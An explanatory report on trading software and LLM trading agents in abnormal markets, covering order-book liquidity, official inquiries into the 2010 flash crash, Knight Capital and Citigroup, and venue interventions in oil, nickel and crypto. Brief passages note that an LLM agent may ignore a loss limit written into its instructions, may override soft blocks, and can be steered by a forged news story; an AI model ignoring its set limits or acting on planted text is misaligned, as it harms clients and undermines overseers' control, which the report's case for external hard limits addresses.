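# Autonomous AI trading agents in abnormal markets: liquidity collapse, manipulated pools and circuit breakers

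## Trading agents, liquidity and the ways to stop trading

A trading agent is software that decides on trades and places them without a person approving each one. Exchanges began routing orders by computer in the 1970s, and by 2010 algorithms were involved in most US share trading. Those programs work from numbers, mainly prices and volumes. Newer LLM agents make decisions using a large language model, which can read news stories, company filings and social media posts alongside the prices. Some already trade customers' money. Robinhood, a US retail broker, reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by Wang and Saxena (2026).

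Any such agent depends on somebody taking the other side of its trade and on the information it reads being genuine. Both conditions hold on most days, but one or both fail in an abnormal market. The episodes that regulators have investigated mostly involve older algorithms, while the evidence on LLM agents comes largely from experiments, so findings about one kind of software do not necessarily apply to the other.

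### The order book

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) state in *Limit Order Books* that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through an order book. An order book is the list of all standing orders, each with a price and a quantity. A standing order to buy is a bid, a standing order to sell is an offer, and the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer is the spread. The table shows an invented share with a full set of bids, and again after nine tenths of the bids at every price have gone.

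| Bid price | Shares bid for, full book | Shares bid for, thin book | Offer price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 1,000 | 100 | $10.02 | 1,000 |
| $9.99 | 2,000 | 200 | $10.03 | 2,000 |
| $9.98 | 3,000 | 300 | $10.04 | 3,000 |
| $9.90 | 9,000 | 900 | $10.10 | 9,000 |
| $9.50 | 15,000 | 1,500 | $10.50 | 15,000 |
| $9.00 | 30,000 | 3,000 | $11.00 | 30,000 |

Suppose an agent sells 5,000 shares at once, expecting the best bid of $10.00. The exchange matches the order with the highest bids first and, among bids at the same price, the earliest first, as *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* describes. In the full book, the agent sells 1,000 shares at $10.00, 2,000 at $9.99 and 2,000 at $9.98. It receives $49,940 instead of $50,000, so the slippage is $60, or a little over a cent a share. The trade lowers the best bid to $9.98, a price impact of two cents.

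In the thin book, the same order uses up the first five rows and then sells 2,000 shares to bidders at $9.00, where some bids remain. The agent receives $47,152, so the slippage is $2,848, or 57 cents a share. The best bid has dropped by 10 percent. Depth fell by a factor of ten, but the cost of selling rose by a factor of 47, because the few bids near the old price run out quickly and the next ones are far lower. A book with a different shape would give a different multiple. The offers have not moved, so software that uses the midpoint between the best bid and best offer as the price registers a fall of 5 percent, while software that uses the last trade registers 10 percent.

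The example holds the order book fixed, but real order books change as people trade. Gould and colleagues repeat a well-known list of what makes a market liquid: a low cost of buying and promptly selling again, depth, and resiliency, meaning how quickly prices recover from a random shock. *Order book approach to price impact* shows that price impact calculated from the average standing book grew much faster with order size than the actual impact of market orders, because a price move attracts new limit orders that absorb part of the selling. The thin-book figures therefore overstate the damage on an ordinary day and are nearly accurate only when new buyers stay away.

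During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, standing orders to buy the main share-index future fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, a loss of 99 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading was frantic at the time, but the official report warned, in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity. The same contracts can change hands many times while almost nobody wants to keep them.

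### Orders, market makers and borrowed money

The agent in the example sent a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available, with no guarantee of what that price will be. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept. With a limit of $9.90, the agent would have sold only 1,500 shares in the thin book. It would have lost less on the sale, but the 3,500 shares it kept would still have been exposed to the fall.

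A stop-loss order becomes a market order when the price reaches a set level. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator, warns that this stop price is only a trigger and that the price obtained can deviate significantly from it. People often mistake the stop price for a guaranteed price. In the thin book, a holder with a stop at $9.80 would get $9.00 at best, because no higher bid remains when the order is triggered. A stop-limit order also sets a minimum price, so it may never sell. The bulletin also notes that a brief fluctuation can trigger a stop, and that firms differ on whether a last trade or a quotation counts as reaching the stop price.

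Many of the bids in a book belong to market makers, firms that quote a buying and a selling price throughout the day and earn the difference. Gould and colleagues name two risks that this income has to cover: the firm may end up holding shares it does not want, and it may be trading with somebody who knows more about their value. In the example, the spread is two cents, so a market maker earns $1,000 by buying and reselling 50,000 shares in calm conditions. It loses the same amount if it has just bought 1,000 shares at $10.00 and the bid drops to $9.00. Both risks grow once prices begin to swing, and each firm can sensibly respond by widening its spread, quoting smaller quantities or canceling its orders. Some exchanges require designated firms to keep quoting, but most traders in a book are free to withdraw their orders.

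Even very large markets lose liquidity in this way. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records that liquidity in the roughly $30 trillion US Treasury market declined briefly when interest rates were volatile, then recovered.

Borrowed money makes matters worse because the owner can be forced to sell. Suppose a trader puts in $2,000, borrows $8,000 and buys 1,000 shares at $10.00. The lender requires the trader's own stake to stay above 15 percent of the position's value. At $9.50 the stake is $1,500 out of $9,500, which is just enough. At $9.00 it is $1,000 out of $9,000, or 11 percent, so the lender or the exchange sells the shares without asking, which is called liquidation. After the agent's order, bids for exactly 1,000 shares remain in the thin book at $9.00. The forced sale uses them all, leaving no bids for the next seller, and the trader has lost half the original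 stake on a 10 percent fall in price.

The borrower and the lender both acted normally in that sequence. The first order lowered the price, and ordinary loan terms then led to the second sale. The Federal Reserve describes the same spiral among financial institutions, where hurried sales cause further price declines that strain other firms. It also reports that hedge-fund borrowing is near all-time highs and that a small number of large funds account for much of it.

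### Three kinds of automated trader

Fixed-rule algorithms follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. They use a limited set of numbers, such as recent prices, volumes and the state of the order book. Wang and Saxena, drawing on earlier literature, give decision times below 0.1 seconds for algorithmic trading and below 0.0001 seconds for high-frequency trading, its fastest form. The algorithm keeps applying its rule even when something happens that the programmer did not foresee. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, one such program sold index futures on 6 May 2010 at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so a collapsing price could not slow it down.

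Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn their own trading rule. The software trades repeatedly in historical or simulated data and receives a reward based on the result, often profit adjusted for risk. Training produces a policy, a function that turns current market numbers into a trade. Applying the policy usually takes one pass through a neural network, so these agents can be fast. However, live markets drift away from the training data, which *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) calls a persistent challenge for the method. The policy still returns a trade for every input, however unusual, and *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) says it can keep exploiting relationships that no longer exist.

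*FineFT* (2025), a study of futures trading, gives an example from bitcoin in 2022. The technical indicators the agent used as inputs shifted abruptly, which the study attributes to a US inflation release that brought in new buyers. The agent could not detect this cause because inflation was not among its inputs. One remedy is to train several policies and switch between them as conditions change. The agent then has to switch soon enough to avoid using the wrong policy after the market has turned, but not so readily that it changes policies for no reason.

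LLM agents read more than conventional trading algorithms and decide more slowly. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which the agent takes in text, figures and sometimes charts, retrieves past experience from memory, reasons to a decision, turns it into an order, and feeds the outcome into the next round. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several copies of a model play analysts, researchers and traders and debate each decision. In its fastest configuration, the median time over five runs was more than 240 seconds. They estimate that daily trading tolerates a delay of about 10 seconds. An agent that makes a single model call would be quicker, but still far slower than a conventional algorithm.

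An LLM agent's behavior in an unfamiliar situation is harder to predict, but its training on a wide range of text can help it there. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) compared language-model bidders with a simple learning algorithm in a simulated market where households sell electricity to one another. The algorithm mostly repeated whichever bid had paid best and occasionally tried another. The two did about equally well until the experimenters raised both the price paid for power fed into the grid and the retail price by 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The algorithm's results then got much worse because it had to rediscover profitable bids by trial and error, while the language model's results hardly changed because it could interpret the new prices and bid accordingly.

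That is evidence against assuming that LLM agents cope worst with change, but it covers a mild case in which the updated information was true and the other side of the market did not disappear. An agent that adapts to whatever it reads will also adapt to a forged story, and Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker who can plant one in a news feed needs no access to the agent itself.

### The abnormal conditions

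Vanished liquidity is the thin order book described above, where the quoted price looks normal until somebody trades on it. A price gap is a jump from one level to another with little or no trading in between, often after news or an overnight close. Stop-loss orders are especially vulnerable to gaps because there may be no one to trade with near the stop price.

A false or manipulated price gives the agent a number that does not reflect what buyers would pay. The fault can lie in the oracle, the data feed that supplies prices to an agent or a smart contract, or in the market where the price is set. In much of crypto trading, smart contracts called liquidity pools replace the order book. They use a formula to set prices based on the tokens they hold, so a large enough trade can shift the price. False news instead distorts the agent's estimate of an asset's value. This problem long predates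 language models. In 2000, a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount.

A trading venue can change what an agent is allowed to do while prices and news stay the same. An exchange can demand more collateral, refuse new positions or cancel trades already made. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010), the owner of the futures exchange involved, called for uniform standards for cancelling or repricing clearly erroneous trades. An agent that doesn't check for such changes can treat a position as sold after the exchange has cancelled the sale.

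### Where a circuit breaker can sit

The closest place to stop trading is the agent's own system. Wang and Saxena argue for a fast path, a rule-based stop that freezes orders or switches to a safe mode without waiting for the language model, and for hard limits on positions and losses that the model cannot change. These limits need to sit outside the model because it may not follow a loss limit written into its instructions, whereas code between the model and the exchange can reject the order. Designers must also choose what the stop does. Freezing orders leaves the existing position exposed, while selling everything sends another market order as prices fall.

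A firm or broker can apply its own checks to every order it handles, and can use a kill switch to cancel an agent's open orders and withdraw its right to trade. These controls keep working even if the agent's software fails or an attacker takes it over. But caps on single accounts do little about herding, because thousands of customers' agents can sell the same share within a few minutes while each order stays well within its account's cap.

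A trading venue can see the combined order flow in an instrument, and its trading halts bind every trader there. On 6 May 2010, CME's system automatically paused trading in the index future for five seconds. According to CME, the pause let traders enter new orders, which led to the recovery, but CME was assessing its own safeguard. The SEC later worked with stock exchanges on pausing trading in a single share when its price moves beyond a set limit. Five seconds is a long time for a fixed-rule algorithm, but an LLM agent that needs four minutes cannot reconsider during such a pause and may send an order after the restart based on prices from before the halt. A liquidity pool has no pause unless its programmers wrote one into the contract.

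A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares, typically after a broad index has fallen by a set amount. It applies even to traders whose brokers impose no limits, but it also stops everyone else from trading, including willing buyers and borrowers who need to sell to meet a lender's demands. It gives no protection when a single share collapses while the index barely moves.

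## Official inquiries into automated trading failures

After a serious trading failure, regulators can demand a firm's order records and internal messages and question its staff. Outside researchers rarely get that material, so official inquiries offer the most detailed accounts of how trading software has behaved in abnormal markets. None of the three cases here involved a language model. In each, people decided what to buy or sell, and software split their instruction, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders that it sent to the market without anyone approving them individually.

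### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The commissions took no view on its conclusions. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the report's executive summary.

Share prices had been falling all day on news of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy the E-Mini, the main US share-index future, had shrunk by more than half, to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The report does not name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely believed to be Waddell & Reed.

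The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used only the algorithm that sold 9 percent of recent volume at any price, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms trade in very large quantities but rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts at once, so they were unlikely to keep what they bought. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., while the fund's program was still selling. The E-Mini fell by about 3 percent in those four minutes. Arbitrage traders, who profit from gaps between related prices, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread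 the fall to the stock market.

As buyers willing to hold contracts became scarce, the high-frequency traders began trading with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The selling program set its quota at 9 percent of the previous minute's volume and counted all of these trades. Those 27,000 contracts would therefore raise its quota for the next minute by about 2,400, twelve times the number the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

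The exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover. The program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, sold the other 40,000 or so in less than six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising rapidly. Its average pace was much faster during the recovery, but heavy selling did the most damage during the fall, when few buyers were left.

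Trading conditions in many individual shares were still getting worse. Market makers had set their software to stop trading when prices moved beyond a limit, and at about 2:45 p.m. prices reached many of these limits. Staff then had to work out whether the price data were wrong and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving their firms exposed on positions they thought were balanced. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Firms that normally filled retail orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where customers' stop-loss orders were adding to the selling.

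Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. The futures exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, which may be why it did not have the same effect.

Some shares had no real bids left, so market orders to sell them were filled at stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, some as low as one cent, that market makers post to meet a duty to quote when they do not want to trade. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share. After the close, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 p.m. level, which covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Slides from the SEC (2010) show about 7.1 million trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., so roughly 0.3 percent were cancelled. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a share at half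 its 2:40 p.m. price did not qualify for cancellation and kept the loss, even though the main indexes closed only about 3 percent down.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

The exchange's owner defended the fund's sale as legitimate hedging. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. The 9 percent figure is weak evidence, because a program set to sell 9 percent of volume will end up near 9 percent whatever damage it does. That volume also included contracts high-frequency traders were trading back and forth.

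Comparing the program's sales with lasting demand is more useful. From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m., sellers who wanted to reduce their exposure to the market sold over 80,000 contracts net, while buyers who wanted to add exposure bought about 50,000. The program alone sold 35,000, more than the shortfall of about 30,000, but other sellers accounted for more than half of the selling. The day's earlier loss of liquidity also mattered. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

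High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used trading records to study these firms' role. They concluded that the firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made the price swings worse. A later version found that the firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. If so, software that was harmless on most days helped to worsen the crash while operating as usual.

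In April 2015, US authorities offered a different explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, so that other traders see false supply or demand. According to the charges, Sarao used a program that kept large sell orders slightly above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they rarely traded. Traders and algorithms that read the order book would see heavy selling and might lower their own prices. Prosecutors alleged that on 6 May 2010 these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all standing orders to sell the E-Mini.

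Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him in 2020 to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He had switched the program off by about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar tactics on many other days without a crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the order data and judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the staff report's explanation, which was a large and badly executed sale in an already fragile market. His false sell orders may still have made that market more fragile, but it is hard to measure how many real buyers they drove away.

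### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is a settlement order that sets out the investigators' findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had written new code to take part in a program for retail orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code went into Knight's order router, the software that turned parent orders into child orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and did not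 test whether Power Peg still worked.

A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

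When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the new code worked correctly on seven servers. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders for customers' orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router.

Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

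Knight stopped sending the orders after about 45 minutes. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other traders were also harmed, as prices moved by more than 10 percent in 37 of the shares, where Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

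The SEC identified several measures that could have prevented the failure, including a second check of the servers and a system for acting on the emails. Those measures would have caught this fault, but a cap on the firm's total position that automatically blocked further orders would have limited the loss from almost any fault. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but nothing similar for the router or the firm as a whole. The $12 million penalty, which was small next to the trading loss, was the first under the rule requiring brokers to control the orders they send to market (SEC, 2013).

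### Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, the software received the wrong instruction and carried it out largely as designed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, each reconstructed the event in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The order screen had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At $7,684.40 a unit, this created a basket of sell orders worth about $444 billion across 349 stocks.

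The trader checked the size in a field that should have displayed this total. Its data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. The correct value was visible elsewhere on the screen, but the trader did not look there.

The software then opened a window containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader dismissed them all at once. The warning about the basket's total value displayed only a message that the value could not be found because market data were missing. The lack of data had also spoiled an earlier check. A final window correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

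Automatic controls stopped most of the basket in stages:

| Stage | Share orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| After hard blocks, which the trader could not override | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system refused orders with missing data or closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

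The hard blocks applied to each share separately and rejected orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A basket of hundreds of orders, each for $1.9 billion of one company's shares, could therefore pass. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, so the block would have rejected the entire London basket.

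Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from where it was when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May 2022, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

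Selling began at 08:56. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff there were calling other trading desks and reading news services to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team had software that filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. That team sent an email about the problem at 09:31 and, after receiving no reply, followed up four hours later.

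By then the trader had already stopped the sale. At 09:07, the trader opened a risk screen expecting a position that would gain about $1.1 billion if the market doubled. The screen showed a position that would lose $800 million and was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million, and the supervisor's share was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a lawyer who advised it.

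### Why the controls failed

The sellers in 2010 and 2022 both used algorithms that paced their orders by trading volume. The 2010 program followed current volume, which its own selling and the high-frequency traders' response helped to increase. Citigroup's algorithm followed a schedule based on historical volumes, so a burst of trading did not make it sell faster. This is probably one reason it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. However, such a schedule does not account for how many buyers are currently in the market, and prices still fell sharply during the Citigroup sale.

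Knight and Citigroup both had limits, but neither firm's limits applied to the combined total of its orders. Splitting a parent order makes each piece look ordinary, so a check on single orders can miss an enormous total. Price limits did not make up for this. Knight's router limited order prices to within 9.5 percent of the market, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders involved. Citigroup's 15 percent threshold took effect only after a large price move. In a deep market, software can build up a huge position before the price moves far, so a price limit is usually slow to act.

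Warnings worked badly at both firms because they relied on someone to read them and act. The Citigroup trader clicked through 711 warning messages, and an earlier incident described by the Prudential Regulation Authority helps explain why. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar warning window and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader explained that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data. People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually unimportant. Three months before that incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

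Some safeguards also relied on the system they were meant to control. Knight's router had no separate check comparing the orders it sent with those it received. At Citigroup, the trader's estimate of the basket's value and the warning about that value both depended on missing data. A safer design would reject an order when data are missing. The futures exchange's pause in 2010 worked independently of traders' software and acted within seconds. The Citigroup trader took about 14 minutes to stop the sale, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its orders.

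The evidence is stronger for the order limit than for the 2010 pause. A $4 billion limit would certainly have rejected a $444 billion basket, provided that the software could calculate the basket's value. Prices began to recover immediately after the pause, and the report's explanation is plausible, but buyers might have returned a few seconds later without it.

### Failures outside the public record

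Regulators investigate failures that cause large losses or visibly disturb a market. Smaller failures mostly become public when a larger one leads investigators to them. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in May 2021, a year before the $444 billion basket, Citigroup's software had sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. Citigroup had switched off a control it considered redundant, and a bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders along with it. The bug also prevented any alert, so the exchange noticed the problem first. The software had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it.

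The SEC's order on Knight's August 2012 failure also described a much smaller one. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Inquiries can help explain how a failure developed, but they cannot establish how often automated trading goes wrong. They do not count faulty orders that hard limits rejected without outsiders knowing, or firms that had the same weaknesses as Knight but were lucky.

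The inquiries also offer little basis for predicting what an LLM agent would have done. An agent in the fund's place in 2010 might have stopped selling when it saw the price collapse, or it might have sold faster. Speed would have been a problem either way, because the steepest part of the crash lasted about four and a half minutes, and the fastest setup of the LLM trading system that Wang and Saxena timed takes almost that long to make one decision. An agent might have read Knight's 97 emails more carefully than the staff did, but one with permission to override Citigroup's soft blocks could have done so, as the trader did. Investigators could trace Knight's failure to a missing counter in a piece of code. A language model's decision to sell has no equivalent code to inspect, so a future inquiry would need a record of what the agent had read and which actions its software allowed.

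## When a trading venue changes its rules or closes positions

Knight and Citigroup lost money because they sent the wrong orders. A trading agent that sends correct orders and predicts the price well can still lose money if the venue changes a rule that the agent's programmers took for granted, or uses a rule for the first time. Four incidents between 2020 and 2025 broke the assumptions that a price cannot fall below zero, that a completed trade is final, that a contract settles at the market price, and that a hedge stays in place until its owner closes it. The software described in the official accounts followed fixed rules.

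### Oil prices below zero

The May 2020 futures contract for US crude oil settled at −$37.63 a barrel on 20 April, the day before it expired. At a negative price, the holder of a contract has to pay someone to take it. Customers of Interactive Brokers, a US broker, held two other contracts that used the same settlement price. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), a settlement order, describes what happened at the broker, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

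The exchange's owner had published three notices about negative prices that month, and the last offered firms a system for testing them. Interactive Brokers was still testing its changes when the price crossed zero at 2:08 p.m. The broker's data feed treated negative prices as errors and rejected them. Customers could not see the real price or enter orders to sell, although a few managed to buy. The software that valued accounts did not receive the negative prices, so it overstated the value of losing accounts and did not liquidate them.

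A separate flaw had let customers build up larger positions as the price fell. For one of the contracts, the broker normally required $8,462.50 of the customer's own money, but its software capped the requirement at the contract's total value. At $2 a barrel, a 1,000-barrel contract required only $2,000, so a customer could buy four with the money normally needed for one. The cap makes sense if prices stop at zero, because a buyer then cannot lose more than the contract is worth. But the contract settled below zero, and a customer who had bought at $2 lost $39,630 per contract.

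Customers lost more than $82.57 million. The broker said it had repaid 272 of them, and it paid a $1.75 million penalty.

The absurd price was real in this case, although discarding such prices is usually a sensible protection against bad data. When a feed starts rejecting prices, a safer system would stop customers from opening positions and alert staff. Entering a price of −$1 in the exchange's test system would have caught the problem beforehand, by showing whether the software could display the price, value an account with it and sell. Tests on historical data would not have helped because, as CFTC commissioner Stump pointed out, oil futures had never traded below zero before.

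### Cancelled nickel trades

The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose by 69 percent on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Freshfields. Early the next morning it more than doubled, to over $100,000 a tonne. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that most of this rise took little over an hour. The LME suspended trading at 08:15, and four hours later it announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made that day. Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024) puts the value of those trades at about $12 billion. The market stayed closed for eight days.

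Anyone who sold at 5 a.m. had a completed sale at an extraordinary price for about seven hours before it was cancelled. Cancellation is more dangerous when the sale is one side of a paired trade. Suppose an agent sells a tonne on the LME at $90,000 and buys a tonne elsewhere at $85,000, expecting a profit of $5,000. After the cancellation, it owns a tonne bought far above the previous day's close, has no sale to match it, and cannot trade on the main market. This can happen even if the agent had good reason to forecast that the two prices would converge.

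Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, claimed about $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million, according to City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*. Both firms accepted the suspension of trading but challenged the cancellation of trades, partly because the LME had not consulted them, as The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange* explains. They lost in the High Court in 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

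The High Court held that both firms had agreed to the LME's rules, including its power to cancel trades, as a condition of trading there, in a passage quoted in Fastmarkets' *LME nickel verdict shows the rules matter*. On this reading, the rules had not changed, and the traders had been wrong from the start to assume that a completed trade was final. The Court of Appeal added that the law required the LME to have this power. A careful limit price would not have protected the traders either, because the LME cancelled all trades, whereas US exchanges in 2010 cancelled only those far from the earlier price.

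Traders also could not rely on the LME's price bands, which automatically limit sudden price moves. The staff on duty overnight were relatively junior and had been trained to recognize only mistaken trades and rogue algorithms as causes of disorder. They disabled the bands during the most extreme part of the rise, which let the price climb much faster than the bands would have allowed. The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million. The LME has since added a daily price limit of 15 percent, but noted that the FCA did not find that price bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025).

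An agent's programmers could have learned of the venue's power to cancel trades by reading its rulebook. Before placing a pair of trades, the agent should calculate what it would lose if the venue cancelled only one of them. During extreme price moves, it should treat recent trades as provisional and compare its own record of positions with the venue's.

### The forced settlement of JELLY

Hyperliquid is a crypto exchange that runs on its own blockchain. It specializes in perpetual futures, or perpetuals, which are contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Traders who are long gain when the price rises, and those who are short gain when it falls. To keep the contract's price close to the token's, longs regularly pay shorts when the contract trades above the token, and shorts pay longs when it trades below.

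On 26 March 2025, a pool of customers' money on Hyperliquid, called the HLP vault, was short 392 million JELLY, a small token, after taking over a trader's position. JELLY's price rose sharply, and the vault faced a potential loss of $12 million. The exchange's validators, who run the computers that confirm its transactions, voted to delist the contract. They closed everyone's positions at $0.0095, the price at which one of the trader's accounts had opened the short. The vault ended with a profit of $703,000, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short squeeze, delists token* (2025).

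Hyperliquid later refunded holders of long positions as if the contract had settled at $0.037555, which it described as the closing price. The announcement, quoted in Lim's *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols*, excluded "flagged addresses". The refund price was almost four times the validators' price. On 392 million tokens, the difference comes to about $11 million. A trader who had bought contracts on a million tokens at $0.02 would have made $17,555 at the higher price but lost $10,500 at the lower one. Most traders who had been right about JELLY were paid, but only because the exchange chose to refund them afterwards.

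The speed of the vote raised doubts about how decentralized the exchange was. A user quoted in Unchained's *A $12M Dessert* replied that Hyperliquid had followed its own published documents. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, treats such emergency responses as an advantage of partly centralized exchanges, since a fully decentralized one could hardly have reacted in time. Both arguments support the power to delist, but they do less to justify a settlement price that rescued an exchange-run vault at customers' expense.

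The positions were large relative to the token's market value, which was a warning sign because a small amount of buying can move the price of a token with a low market value. Hyperliquid has since tied its limits on total positions to each token's market value, and an agent could apply a similar limit itself. Validators now vote on delistings on the blockchain, and a delisting takes effect automatically once enough of them agree, AMBCrypto reported. An agent can therefore watch for a vote, although it may have little time to act.

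### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14 percent, from that day's high of $122,574 to a low of $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. Smaller tokens fell much further, and cryptonewz's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* reports an average fall of about 47 percent across the tokens that CoinDesk Data tracks.

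Many traders had borrowed heavily. Chitra notes that perpetuals exchanges allow positions of up to 125 times the trader's own money, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures in Chicago. At 125 times, a price move of 0.8 percent against the trader wipes out their stake. Exchanges reported liquidating about $19 billion of positions, the largest total on record.

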